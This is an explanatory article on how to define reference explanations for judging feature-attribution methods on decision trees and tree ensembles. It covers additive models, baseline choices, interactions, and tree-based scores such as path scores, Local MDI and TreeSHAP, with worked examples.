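# Reference explanations for decision trees and other non-additive models: the problem of evaluating feature attributions

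## What a reference explanation is, and why additive models supply one

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one per input feature, that measure how much each feature contributed to a single prediction of a machine-learning model. If a bank's model puts an applicant's risk of default at 30 per cent, an attribution might give +12 percentage points to a short credit history and −5 to a high income. Different methods often produce different attributions for the same prediction. To find out which is right, a researcher needs a reference explanation, which is the attribution (or set of features) taken as correct when scoring a method. Much of the literature calls it the ground truth. For some simple models the reference follows from the model's formula, but the field has no accepted reference for decision trees or for the large collections of trees that practitioners use on tabular data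 (data in rows and columns).

A decision tree passes an input through a sequence of tests. Each test, or split, compares one feature with a threshold (is income above 30,000?) and sends the input left or right until it reaches an end point, called a leaf, that holds the output. The output is a number in regression and a class or a probability in classification. A learning algorithm chooses the splits from training data. Single trees are easy to read but often inaccurate, so practitioners combine hundreds of them. A random forest trains each tree on a random resample of the data and averages their outputs. Boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) lists random forests, along with the widely used boosting programs XGBoost and CatBoost, as the ensemble methods that improve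 on a single tree.

Attributions are local, meaning that each concerns one prediction. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines a local attribution as a vector with one component per feature, each estimating that feature's importance for the prediction at hand. Global importance scores, which tree software has long supplied, describe a feature's weight across a whole dataset, so they are the same for every row. One common global score, as *midr* (2025) describes it, adds up how much the splits on a feature reduce the mixing of classes within the tree's nodes. Another is the increase in the model's error when a feature's column is shuffled. A global score cannot serve as the reference for a local attribution, because a feature can dominate a model globally and still contribute nothing to the prediction for a particular applicant.

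### Three attribution methods

Most tests of attributions include LIME, KernelSHAP and local permutation importance. All three are model-agnostic, meaning they use only the outputs of the explained model (the trained model whose prediction needs explaining). They can therefore be applied to a forest as easily as to a linear regression.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME generates altered copies of the input, runs the explained model on each, and fits a linear model with few features to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution.

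*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values. These come from cooperative game theory, where they are used to divide a payout among players. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added to those already known, taken over all the orders in which features could be added. Features not yet known take values from background data. KernelSHAP estimates these averages with one weighted linear regression, in which a subset of s of the M features has weight (M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)], where C(M, s) is the number of subsets of that size.

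Local permutation importance replaces a row's value for one feature at a time with the values from other rows of the dataset, and averages the resulting change. *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models* (Casalicchio, Molnar and Bischl, 2018) defines the score using the model's loss, which requires the true label. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021) averages the change in the model's output instead, so the score measures only the effect on the prediction.

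KernelSHAP's scores add up to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction, and LIME's approximate the prediction in a similar way. Permutation scores need not add up to any particular quantity. The two additive methods can disagree even on an easy problem. Rahnama, in *evaluating local explanations with mias*, shows LIME and KernelSHAP disagreeing widely about one flower in the small Iris dataset, as classified by a random forest with 99.9 per cent accuracy. The forest's accuracy does not help to choose between the two explanations, because it only measures how well the forest classifies flowers. Such disagreement is not unusual. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order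 of features and 0 means no relation.

### The blame problem

When two lists of attributions disagree, either one of them is wrong or they answer different questions, and the disagreement alone does not show which. A reference explanation could settle this, but *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which proposes an attribution method and a benchmark for it, notes that real tabular data come without correct attributions. Evaluators have therefore relied on substitutes. Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, sorts these substitutes by their assumptions and finds that nearly all share a weakness, which the paper calls the blame problem. When an explanation does badly, the test does not show whether the fault lies with the explanation or with the explained model.

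The perturbation test alters the features that an explanation ranks high and records how the prediction changes. In Rahnama's example, LIME gives high scores to the body of a bird in a photograph. When the evaluator blanks out the body, the image classifier still outputs a kind of bird, so LIME scores poorly on the test. Rahnama blames the classifier, because its output on an altered photograph is unreliable. But the result is also consistent with a possible defence of the test, that an explanation should describe the classifier as it is, including its strange behaviour on blanked photographs.

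Evaluations on synthetic data have the same problem. The researcher generates labels from a chosen formula, trains a model on them, and treats the features in the formula as the reference. If an attribution differs from the formula, the model may have learned something else. Rahnama cites a benchmark built from clusters of points, where the reference gives no importance to a feature on which the trained network's nearest decision boundary clearly depends. An attribution that correctly described this network would score worse. Rahnama says two other designs also have the blame problem. Some evaluators scramble a network's weights and expect the explanation to change, but the scrambled network may keep much of what it learned. Others ask people to predict the model's output from its explanation, but people may fail because they lack knowledge about the task.

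The exception is a reference that comes from the explained model itself, when the model is simple enough to read. The evaluator alters no input, retrains nothing, and need not assume that training recovered a formula. If the attribution differs from what the model computes, the model cannot be at fault. Rahnama concedes that success on a readable model does not carry over to the unreadable ones that LIME and similar methods exist to explain, and that each class of model needs its own reference. A mismatch can also be blamed on the explanation only if the reference is itself beyond dispute, a condition that Rahnama's argument does not emphasize.

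### Reading the terms off the formula

An additive model's output, perhaps after a transformation, is a constant plus one term per feature. Those terms are the natural candidates for a reference explanation. In *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023) call them model-intrinsic additive scores and derive them for three kinds of model.

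Linear regression needs no derivation. The model is

f(x) = w_0 + w_1·x_1 + … + w_M·x_M

and the score of feature j is w_j·x_j. The weight w_j alone would not serve, because it is the same for every input and so amounts to a global description. Some benchmarks have nonetheless used the bare weights of a model as the reference for every row, a choice that Rahnama criticises on this ground.

Logistic regression, a standard model for two-class problems, puts the same kind of sum, z = w_0 + w_1·x_1 + … + w_M·x_M, through an S-shaped curve, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The probability p is not a sum of single-feature terms, because the same increase in z changes p a lot when p is near one half and hardly at all when p is near 0 or 1. The effect of one feature on p therefore depends on the values of the others. But the odds p / (1 − p) equal e^z, so the log odds equal z, and on that scale the scores are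 again w_j·x_j. The attribution method must then explain the log odds too, so Rahnama and colleagues apply LIME, KernelSHAP and permutation importance to the log-odds function instead of the probability.

Gaussian naive Bayes works differently. For each class it fits a normal distribution to each feature separately, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and it assumes that the features are independent within a class. Bayes' theorem then makes the probability of class c proportional to the class's overall frequency P(c) times the product of the densities N(x_j; μ_cj, σ_cj). Dividing the expression for class 1 by the one for class 0 removes the common denominator P(x), and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

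log odds = log [P(1) / P(0)] + Σ_j log [N(x_j; μ_1j, σ_1j) / N(x_j; μ_0j, σ_0j)]

The score of feature j is its log likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the value x_j fits class 1 than class 0. The model is additive as long as each score depends on only one feature, so a score can be a nonlinear function of its feature. For example, the score is a curve if the feature's standard deviation differs between the two classes.

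Once the terms are known, an evaluator computes an attribution for the same input and measures its similarity to the terms, usually by rank correlation of the absolute values. Across 40 tabular datasets, Rahnama and colleagues found that LIME and SHAP matched the terms of linear regressions but often did not match those of logistic regressions and naive Bayes models.

### The choice of baseline

For example, a logistic regression with two features might have log odds of −1 + 2·x1 − 0.5·x2. For the input x1 = 1, x2 = 2, the scores are 2 and −1. With the constant −1, they sum to log odds of 0, a probability of one half. If the features average 0.5 and 2 over the dataset, and we measure each term from its feature's average instead of from zero, the score of x1 becomes 2·(1 − 0.5) = 1 and the score of x2 becomes −0.5·(2 − 2) = 0.

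| Terms measured from | Constant | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| the feature means | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The constant would normally change as well, but here the two adjustments cancel. Both rows are exact accounts of the same prediction by the same model. In one, x2 lowers the log odds by 1, while in the other it contributes nothing because its value is average. The formula alone doesn't determine which account is the reference.

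In 2021, Rahnama and colleagues anticipated a similar objection, that infinitely many lists of numbers add up to a given output and theirs need not be the true one. They answered that the model's terms are the only decomposition it uses to produce its log odds. They are right to rule out most of the alternatives. When one feature of an additive model changes and the rest stay fixed, only that feature's term changes, so the output changes by the same amount. If the features can vary independently, two additive decompositions of the same function can therefore differ only by a constant for each feature, with the intercept absorbing the difference. A baseline is needed to fix these constants.

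The answer fails because of those constants. A naive Bayes model with one feature, equally frequent classes, class means of 2 and 0, and standard deviations of 1 has log odds of 2x − 2. A logistic regression with weight 2 and intercept −2 computes the same function. At x = 1, the naive Bayes score is 0, because that value is equally likely under both classes, while the logistic regression score is 2. The scores differ only because naive Bayes includes the constant −2 in the feature's score, while logistic regression keeps it as a separate intercept.

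Attribution methods use their own baselines. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value is w_j·(x_j − E[x_j]), where E[x_j] is the feature's mean. An exact Shapley calculation on the two-feature model above would return 1 and 0. An evaluator who used 2 and −1 as the reference would count both values as errors, although the calculation is correct. For permutation importance, replacing x_j with every value in the dataset and averaging the change in the prediction gives w_j·(E[x_j] − x_j), which is the Shapley value with its sign reversed. Exact versions of the two methods would therefore rank features by absolute size in the same order on every additive model, given the same background data. If KernelSHAP and permutation importance score differently on such models, the cause must be estimation error or different background data, not that one method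 is additive and the other isn't.

A change of baseline can also upset the ranking. Rahnama and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the logical AND of two inputs, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and report weights of 0.422 for each feature and an intercept of 0.69. At the input (1, 0) the scores are 0.422 and 0, from which they conclude that only the first feature contributes. If the four possible inputs occur equally often, each feature averages 0.5, and the scores measured from the means are 0.211 and −0.211. The two features now tie, pulling in opposite directions. (The fitted model gives a probability of 0.75 to an input whose AND is 0, so it has not learned the function. That does no harm to the scores, which describe the model and not the task.)

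Researchers often set the baseline, without saying so, when they prepare the data. Rahnama and colleagues normally rescale each numerical feature to a mean of zero before training, so w_j·x_j is already measured from the mean. They do not rescale the yes-or-no columns that encode categories this way. When a category is absent, its column holds 0 and the reference score is 0, whereas a method that measures from the mean assigns minus the weight times the category's share of the rows. Scaling each feature to run from 0 to 1 moves the zero point to the feature's minimum. When Rahnama and colleagues switched to this scaling across 20 datasets, the average rank correlation with the logistic regression terms fell from 0.497 to 0.15 for LIME and from 0.55 to 0.165 for permutation importance, while the models' predictive accuracy hardly changed. The moved zero point would explain the fall for permutation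 importance, but it does not obviously explain why KernelSHAP stayed at about 0.40, so there is probably another cause too.

The additive reference is still useful. Sarpong and Commey conclude from their survey that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and every additive attribution they review needs a reference point, whether zero, the mean or a sample from the data. For an additive model, this assumption is small and easy to state, because choosing the baseline determines every score.

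### The open problem

Rahnama and colleagues defend tests on such simple models as a sanity check, arguing that a method that fails on an easy case is unlikely to do well on a hard one. That seems fair, provided the method and the reference share a baseline. But passing is weak evidence that a method will do well on a hard case, because an additive model contains no interactions. These are parts of the output that depend jointly on two or more features and that no sum of single-feature terms can reproduce. A method can therefore pass without dividing a joint effect between the features that produce it, even though such effects are common in trees.

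Rahnama remarks in the 2023 paper on the blame problem that the search for a reference is somewhat contradictory, since a model from which one could extract the true scores would hardly count as a black box. A single decision tree is not a black box, because a reader can inspect every split and leaf value and trace any prediction by hand. Yet it has no separate term for each feature that the reader could take as the true score.

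Rahnama and colleagues write that their evaluation would work for any model that can be transformed into an additive one, and they would like to extend it to trees. They see the major challenge as deriving intrinsic scores for models whose additive structure is harder to find than that of logistic regression or naive Bayes. Rahnama's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Local Feature Attribution Explanations*, extends the scores to models that rank items, including neural networks built to be additive. For random forests and gradient boosting, the thesis instead uses perturbation tests, which use no reference explanation.

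## Why a decision tree does not divide into one score per feature

A decision tree is also a sum, but it has one term per leaf instead of one per feature. Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024), in *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning*, write it as

f(x) = Σ_m v_m · Π_{j in S_m} [l_mj ≤ x_j < u_mj]

Here v_m is the output value of leaf m, and S_m is the set of features that the tree tests on the path to that leaf. Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. If the tree tests a feature several times on that path, l and u bound the interval that passes all of those tests. Any input meets all the conditions of exactly one leaf, so one product equals 1, the rest equal 0, and the sum returns that leaf's value. Ensembles have the same form, except that the sum runs over the leaves of all the trees and each leaf value is multiplied by the weight of its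 tree.

A decision tree differs from an additive model because its formula multiplies conditions together. In a linear regression, each weight multiplies one feature, whereas each leaf value in a tree multiplies all the conditions that define the leaf. If a leaf holds applicants under 25 with incomes below 30,000, its value applies only when both conditions hold, and the formula does not split that value into an age part and an income part.

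### Two trees, one function

Suppose that x1 and x2 can each be 0 or 1. Tree A splits on x1 first. If x1 is 0, it outputs 0 and stops. If x1 is 1, it splits on x2 and outputs 0 or 1 to match. Tree B does the same with the features swapped. Their leaf sums are

A: 0·[x1 = 0] + 0·[x1 = 1]·[x2 = 0] + 1·[x1 = 1]·[x2 = 1]

B: 0·[x2 = 0] + 0·[x2 = 1]·[x1 = 0] + 1·[x1 = 1]·[x2 = 1]

Only the last term of each sum can differ from zero, and it equals x1·x2. Both trees therefore compute the logical AND.

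To see how much of this function is additive, suppose that x1 and x2 are independent and that each equals 1 half the time. Writing x1 as 1/2 + (x1 − 1/2), doing the same for x2, and multiplying out gives

x1·x2 = 1/4 + (1/2)(x1 − 1/2) + (1/2)(x2 − 1/2) + (x1 − 1/2)(x2 − 1/2)

The constant 1/4 is the average output. The next two terms involve one feature each, as in an additive model, and the last involves both.

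| Input (x1, x2) | Constant | x1 alone | x2 alone | Joint term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

At (1, 1) the output is 0.75 above average. Each feature accounts for 0.25 on its own, and the remaining 0.25 arises only because both features equal 1. Nothing in either tree determines how to divide this remainder between the features. Shapley values split it equally, which seems natural here because the function treats the two features alike. Most functions lack this symmetry, and for them an equal split is a convention. One could just as well divide the remainder in proportion to what each feature accounts for on its own.

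### Changing the output scale

Logistic regression is additive in log odds, and perhaps a tree would be additive on some other scale, since some interactions depend on the scale. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a product X1·X2 of two numbers between 0 and 1. The product contains an interaction, but its logarithm, log X1 + log X2, does not.

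Geneticists meet the same problem in real data. In *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) examined whether genetic scores have different effects in men and women across 32 traits in the UK Biobank, a large health database. Of 188 significant interactions, 46 per cent lost significance under some power transformation of the trait, and 23 per cent did so under a log transformation. The interaction for height disappeared on the log scale, while those for testosterone mostly remained.

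Trees A and B also compute a product, so the logarithm looks promising. It fails because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, and every other transformation fails too. Suppose that some transformation g made the function additive, so that g(f) = a(x1) + b(x2) with finite terms. Three of the four inputs have output 0, which means that

a(0) + b(0) = a(0) + b(1) = a(1) + b(0) = g(0)

The first equality implies b(0) = b(1), and comparing the first sum with the third implies a(0) = a(1). Then g(1) = a(1) + b(1) = a(0) + b(0) = g(0), so the transformation gives outputs 0 and 1 the same value and erases the difference that the attribution should explain. The proof uses only the fact that the two outputs differ, so it also applies to a tree with leaf probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 in the same places.

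A monotone transformation cannot remove the interaction in AND, because three of the four outputs are tied. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* gives the usual rule from measurement theory, that a monotone transformation can remove any interaction whose lines do not cross on the interaction graph. AND is an exception, since its lines do not cross (raising one feature never lowers the output). Without ties, the rule would hold. If the outputs for (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) were 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1, a transformation could map them to 0, 1, 2 and 3, which are additive.

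Ties are normal in trees because every input that reaches a leaf receives the same output. In tree A, x2 has no effect when x1 is 0 and a large effect when x1 is 1. In a model that is additive on any scale, a feature that has no effect at one setting of the other features has no effect at any setting. The proof therefore covers any tree in which a feature changes the output on one side of a split and has no effect on the other. Learning algorithms routinely produce such trees because they choose the splits in each branch separately.

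If an evaluator approximates AND with a logistic regression, the scores depend on which approximation the evaluator picks. A model with log odds of k·(x1 + x2 − 1.5) approximates AND as closely as desired when k is large enough, and so does one with log odds of k·(2·x1 + x2 − 2.5). The features have equal weights in the first model and weights in a ratio of two to one in the second. In both models, the weights grow without limit as the fit improves.

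### How far ensembles depart from additivity

Boosted trees with a single split each do not have this problem. Each tree uses only one feature, so one can group the trees by feature, and all the trees that split on income add up to one step function of income. The model is therefore additive, and the baseline is the only choice left in defining its reference explanation. In a classifier, the sum is usually the log odds, so the model is additive in the log odds but not in the probabilities.

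Deeper trees allow interactions, but as Yang and colleagues point out, a path in a tree of depth d tests at most d different features, so no interaction can involve more than d. This is an upper limit. For example, a tree that splits on x1 and then on x2 in both branches, with leaf values 0, 1, 1 and 2, computes x1 + x2, which contains no interaction. With ten features, a model can have up to 10 effects at depth 1, 55 at depth 2, and 1,023 if depth is unlimited.

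Yang and colleagues also measured how much interactions add to accuracy. They trained XGBoost models with maximum depths from 1 to 5. One dataset was simulated. Its target was 10·sin(π·x1·x2) + 20·(x3 − 0.5)² + 10·x4 + 5·x5 plus noise, and five other features had no effect. Another dataset recorded hourly bicycle rentals on a log scale.

| Maximum depth | Test error, simulated data | Test error, bicycle rentals |
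|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.423 | 0.662 |
| 2 | 0.509 | 0.413 |
| 3 | 0.571 | 0.401 |
| 4 | 0.622 | 0.396 |
| 5 | 0.693 | 0.395 |

Allowing pairs of features to interact cut the error sharply in both cases, but allowing larger interactions reduced it little further or increased it. On a simulated credit dataset, even pairs made little difference. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) reports a similar pattern in XGBoost models of nine real datasets. Single-feature effects and pairs together reproduced each model's output with an error of 0.1 to 3 per cent of the output's variance. These errors are averages over many rows, so a particular prediction can still depend heavily on a larger interaction.

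The simulated data also illustrate Rahnama's warning about taking references from the formula that generated the data. That formula contains one interacting pair, but the depth-2 model contained about 45, nearly all of them trivial. When Yang and colleagues pruned the model to its strongest effects, the test error fell to around 0.425, so the extra pairs were mostly noise. A reference for the unpruned model would still have to include them, because they were part of that model.

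A random forest averages its trees, and Lengerich and colleagues prove that the interaction in an average is the average of the interactions, so interactions vanish only if they cancel. For example, the logical OR, which is 1 when at least one input is 1, has the same single-feature terms as AND and the same joint term with the opposite sign. Averaging an AND tree with an OR tree therefore gives (x1 + x2)/2, which is additive. But the trees in a forest are fitted to resamples of the same data, so they probably repeat a strong interaction more often than they reverse it. Averaging trees A and B, for instance, gives AND again. Boosting does not remove interactions either, since nothing in the fitting leads a new tree to cancel an interaction that predicts well.

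### Three choices behind any reference

To turn a tree into one score per feature, an evaluator has to decide separately how to divide the interactions among features, what baseline to measure the effects from, and whether the reference should describe the tree or only the function it computes.

In an additive model, the choice of baseline only shifts constants. In a tree it changes how much of the output counts as joint in the first place. If x1 equals 1 with probability p and x2 equals 1 with probability q, independently, the expansion becomes

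x1·x2 = p·q + q·(x1 − p) + p·(x2 − q) + (x1 − p)(x2 − q)

Suppose x1 is 1 with probability p = 0.9 and x2 is 1 with probability q = 0.1. At (1, 1), the constant is 0.09, the part due to x1 alone is 0.01, the part due to x2 alone is 0.81, and the joint term is 0.09. If we split the joint term equally, x1 scores 0.055 and x2 scores 0.855, whereas both score 0.375 in the balanced case. The scores differ only because the population changed, since the tree, the input and the rule for dividing interactions are the same. If we measure from zero instead (p = q = 0), the joint term is the whole output.

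The effect also occurs outside toy examples. Lengerich and colleagues trained models to imitate COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in bail decisions, and found that the strength of the single-feature effects varied considerably with the assumed distribution of the data. They consider the true distribution the correct one for interpretation but acknowledge that it is rarely known.

The remaining choice is whether to explain the tree or the function it computes, which is the same for trees A and B. At the input (0, 0), tree A tests only x1 before it outputs 0, and tree B tests only x2. An engineer who wants to know how tree A arrived at its output could fairly say that x2 played no part. Someone who wants to know how the output depends on the inputs would treat the two features alike, because the function is symmetric in them. Scores that follow the decision path can therefore differ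 between A and B, while Shapley values computed from the function alone cannot. A benchmark that uses either approach as its reference will penalize methods that correctly answer the other question.

### Whether one score per feature is the right target

Gosiewska and Biecek (2020) argue in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* that an additive explanation of a non-additive model leaves out part of what the model does, and that explanations should report interactions separately. Their main example is a random forest trained on *Titanic* passenger records, which gives a two-year-old boy in second class a 96 per cent chance of survival. LIME scores his age at −0.16 and SHAP at +0.41.

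That disagreement is weak evidence by itself, since LIME and SHAP can also diverge on additive models. A third method, Break Down, gives better evidence. It sets the features to the boy's values one at a time and records how the average prediction changes. Setting sex, then class, then age gives −6.6 percentage points for class and +81.2 for age. Setting age before class gives +48.0 for class and +26.6 for age. The total is the same, but 54.6 points move from age to class, which turns second class from a disadvantage into an advantage. Those points are the interaction between age and class, and Break Down assigns all of them to whichever of the two it sets last.

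Gosiewska and Biecek also tried to measure how common such cases are, using 5,600 explanations of four kinds of model on 28 datasets. They state that about 71 per cent contained interactions, but the counts in their tables add up to about 36 per cent. That 36 per cent includes 205 explanations of boosted one-split trees, which are additive models. They attribute these detections to correlated features, but if the method was applied to probabilities, the output scale may be a better explanation, because such models are additive only in their log odds. Among the three non-additive kinds of model, the share is about 44 per cent, so interactions are common in explanations of tree ensembles but probably occur in fewer than half.

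A single list of scores does lose information, as the objection says. But people who use attributions often want a short list, and Gosiewska and Biecek concede that explanations with interactions may be harder to understand. A full account can be very long. Yang and colleagues' depth-3 model of the bicycle rentals had 91 separate effects for only eight features, even after pruning. A benchmark that scores LIME or KernelSHAP also needs a reference in the same form as their output. An evaluator who reported interactions separately would not have to divide them among the features, but would still have to make the other two choices. The joint term of AND at (1, 1) is 0.25 in one population and 0.09 in another, and trees A and B test different features at (0, 0).

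## Scores read from the structure of the tree

A reference explanation can be defined by scores taken from the tree's splits, its leaf values and the number of training rows in each node, if we accept that trees A and B can receive different scores. The argument for this is that a tree computes its output by following one decision path, the sequence of splits from the root to the leaf that the input reaches, and splits elsewhere in the tree play no part. The proposed scores differ mainly in what they record at each split.

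### Counting splits on the path

The simplest score is the number of splits on a feature along the decision path, divided by the total number of splits on that path. Akhavan Rahnama and Bütepage (2022) designed it for models that rank search results, in *Evaluating Local Model-Agnostic Explanations of Learning to Rank Models with Decision Paths*. (Akhavan Rahnama is the Rahnama who described the blame problem.) For an ensemble, they average the score over the trees. In their example, the path for one document tests four features once each, so each scores 0.25 and every other feature scores 0. They argue that an accurate explanation must treat the features on the path as important, because nothing else inside the tree controls the output.

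The counts add up to 1 instead of to the prediction. They also have no sign, so they cannot show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. A feature can get credit even if it made no difference. Suppose a tree splits on x1 first and then on x2 in both branches, and returns the same value whenever x2 is negative. For an input with a negative x2, x1 gets half the credit, although changing x1 alone would not change the output.

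### Path scores

A path score measures how much the average output changes at each split. Ando Saabas proposed the method in a blog post in 2014, and Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, later analysed it. Every node has an average, which is the mean output over the training rows that reach it. Whenever the path passes through a split on feature j, the method credits j with the change in that average:

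score of j = Σ [average of the next node on the path − average of the current node]

The sum runs over the nodes on the path that split on j. When we add the scores of all features, the intermediate averages cancel, so the total is the leaf value minus the root average, which is the whole gap between this prediction and the average prediction. In an ensemble, we combine the trees' scores in the same way as their outputs. Calculating the scores takes little more computation than making the prediction.

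Suppose the features in trees A and B are independent and each equals 1 half the time. At (1, 1), the split on x1 in tree A raises the average from 0.25 at the root to 0.5, and the split on x2 raises it to 1 at the leaf. So x1 scores 0.25 and x2 scores 0.50. Tree B has the splits in reverse order, so x1 scores 0.50 and x2 scores 0.25. In both trees the feature tested later scores higher, although the function is symmetric in the two features. At (0, 0), the path through tree A has only one split, where the average drops from 0.25 to 0, so the scores are (−0.25, 0). In tree B they are (0, −0.25).

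Lundberg and colleagues identified this bias toward late splits in trees that compute the AND of many features. With k independent, evenly split features, each split on the path to the leaf with value 1 doubles the node average, so the first split scores 1/2^k and the last scores 1/2. With ten features, the last one receives about 500 times as much credit as the first. Lundberg and colleagues find this particularly troubling because learning algorithms pick the most useful splits first, so the features near the root are probably the most important.

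They also show that a feature's path score can fall when the model comes to depend on it more. Adding 0.1·x2 to the function in the running example raises the output at (1, 1) to 1.1 and the output at (0, 1) to 0.1. A learning algorithm would now split on x2 first, because that split separates the outputs better. The averages along the path are then 0.3, 0.6 and 1.1, so x2 scores 0.3, compared with 0.5 in tree A, which depended on x2 less.

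Akhavan Rahnama and Bütepage use path scores, which they call impurity scores, as a second reference. They proposed the count partly because a feature that the path tests many times can have a low path score if each test changes the average only slightly. Their worked example shows how easy it is to make mistakes when tracking these changes. It starts from a root average of 0.375 and lists changes of 0.231, −0.074, −0.074 and 0.057. These add up to a final average of 0.515, which is not among the node averages quoted in the example, and the example appears to count the step from 0.606 to 0.532 for two features.

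### Scores based on impurity

Impurity measures how mixed the training labels in a node are, and is zero if they all agree. The global score that adds up the reductions in impurity is called mean decrease in impurity (MDI). Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2021) turned this into a score for single predictions, called Local MDI, in *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests*. Local MDI follows the decision path as path scores do, but credits each feature with the reduction in impurity at its splits. The local scores of the training rows average to the global score.

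When a split leads to a node with higher impurity, its feature receives a negative score. Gini impurity, a common measure, is 2p(1 − p) for a share p of ones. In tree A, it is 0.375 at the root, 0.5 at the node with x1 = 1 and 0 at each leaf. At (1, 1), x1 therefore scores −0.125 and x2 scores 0.5. The score for x1 is negative because learning x1 = 1 made the label less certain, even though it raised the expected output. At (0, 0), x1 scores 0.375, although learning x1 = 0 lowered the expected output.

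Local MDI measures the wrong quantity for a reference attribution, which should show how a feature moved the prediction. Sutera and colleagues point out that its scores have the advantage of not depending on how the output is scaled. They also say that the scores reflect properties of the data distribution more than those of a particular model.

*Local MDI+* (Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues, 2025) builds on a different way of writing a tree, as a linear model. Each split becomes a new variable, which is 0 for rows that never reach the split. If N_L training rows go left and N_R go right, the variable equals √(N_R / N_L) for a row on the left and −√(N_L / N_R) for a row on the right. An ordinary linear regression of the training labels on these variables reproduces the tree's predictions exactly. One can then score a feature as in any linear model, by summing coefficient times value over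 the variables from its splits.

In this plain form, the method gives the same result as path scores. If the average labels on the two sides are m_L and m_R, the coefficient of the split is √(N_L·N_R)·(m_L − m_R) / (N_L + N_R). For a row on the left, coefficient times value is

N_R·(m_L − m_R) / (N_L + N_R) = m_L − (N_L·m_L + N_R·m_R) / (N_L + N_R)

The right-hand side is the left branch's average minus the node's average, which is the change a path score records.

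Liang and colleagues then alter the regression in three ways. They add each feature's raw value as a further variable, include the rows that the forest left out when it resampled the data for that tree, and use an elastic net, a penalised regression that shrinks the coefficients. A feature scores 0 in any tree that never splits on it, and the final scores are averages over the trees.

The experiments on Local MDI+ use random forests on six regression and six classification datasets, and compare it with LIME, TreeSHAP (a method for computing Shapley values from trees) and Local MDI. The main test keeps only the top-ranked features of each training row, replaces the rest with their averages, trains a new forest on the altered rows, and measures its accuracy on unaltered test data. A better ranking should preserve more useful information.

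| Method | Average rank, top 10% of features kept | Average rank, top 40% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Local MDI+ | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| LIME | 2.17 | 2.33 |
| TreeSHAP | 2.83 | 3.08 |
| Local MDI | 3.75 | 3.50 |

Ranks are averaged over the 12 datasets, and 1 is best. With gradient boosting in place of random forests, Local MDI+ again did best when the top 10 per cent were kept, ranking 1.08 against 2.33 for LIME and 2.58 for TreeSHAP. All three changes to the regression helped. Without them, Local MDI+ ranked 2.50 in the random-forest test.

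Liang and colleagues also generated labels from known formulas, using real feature values, and checked how well each method separated the features in the formula from the rest. Local MDI+ did best across linear formulas and formulas with interactions. In another simulation, the formula used six of 100 features, and those six were correlated with 44 irrelevant ones. When the correlation was strong, the other three methods ranked unrelated noise features above the six features in the formula, while Local MDI+ still ranked those six first. Its top features also varied least across five forests trained with different random seeds.

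This is good evidence that Local MDI+ finds features that predict the label, but weak evidence that its scores describe the forest. The penalised regression fits the labels again and no longer reproduces the tree's predictions, so its scores describe a new model built from the tree's splits. The retraining test favours such scores because the retrained forest also has to predict the labels. Using Local MDI+ as a reference would bring back the blame problem, since LIME could disagree with it and still describe the forest correctly.

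### Path-dependent TreeSHAP

Lundberg and colleagues traced the bias of path scores to the fact that they introduce the features in a single order, the order of the decision path. Shapley values average over all orders. This requires a value function, meaning a rule for what the model outputs when only some features are known. In the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP, the rule works down from the root:

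- If the split tests a known feature, follow the branch that the input would take.
- If the split tests an unknown feature, follow both branches and average the results, weighting each by its share of the training rows at that node.
- At a leaf, return the leaf value.

As with path scores, the results add up to the prediction minus the root average. Applying the rule to every subset of M features would take time proportional to 2^M. Lundberg and colleagues found a way to process all subsets in one pass through the tree, in time that grows with the number of leaves times the square of the depth.

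For trees A and B with independent, evenly split features, the rule gives 0.25 at (1, 1) when neither feature is known, 0.5 when only one is known, and 1 when both are. Each feature therefore scores 0.375, which matches the equal split of the joint term. The table compares these scores with the others, written as (score of x1, score of x2).

| Score | A at (1, 1) | B at (1, 1) | A at (0, 0) | B at (0, 0) |
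|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of splits | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Path score | (0.25, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.25) | (−0.25, 0) | (0, −0.25) |
| Local MDI | (−0.125, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.125) | (0.375, 0) | (0, 0.375) |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | (0.375, 0.375) | (0.375, 0.375) | (−0.125, −0.125) | (−0.125, −0.125) |

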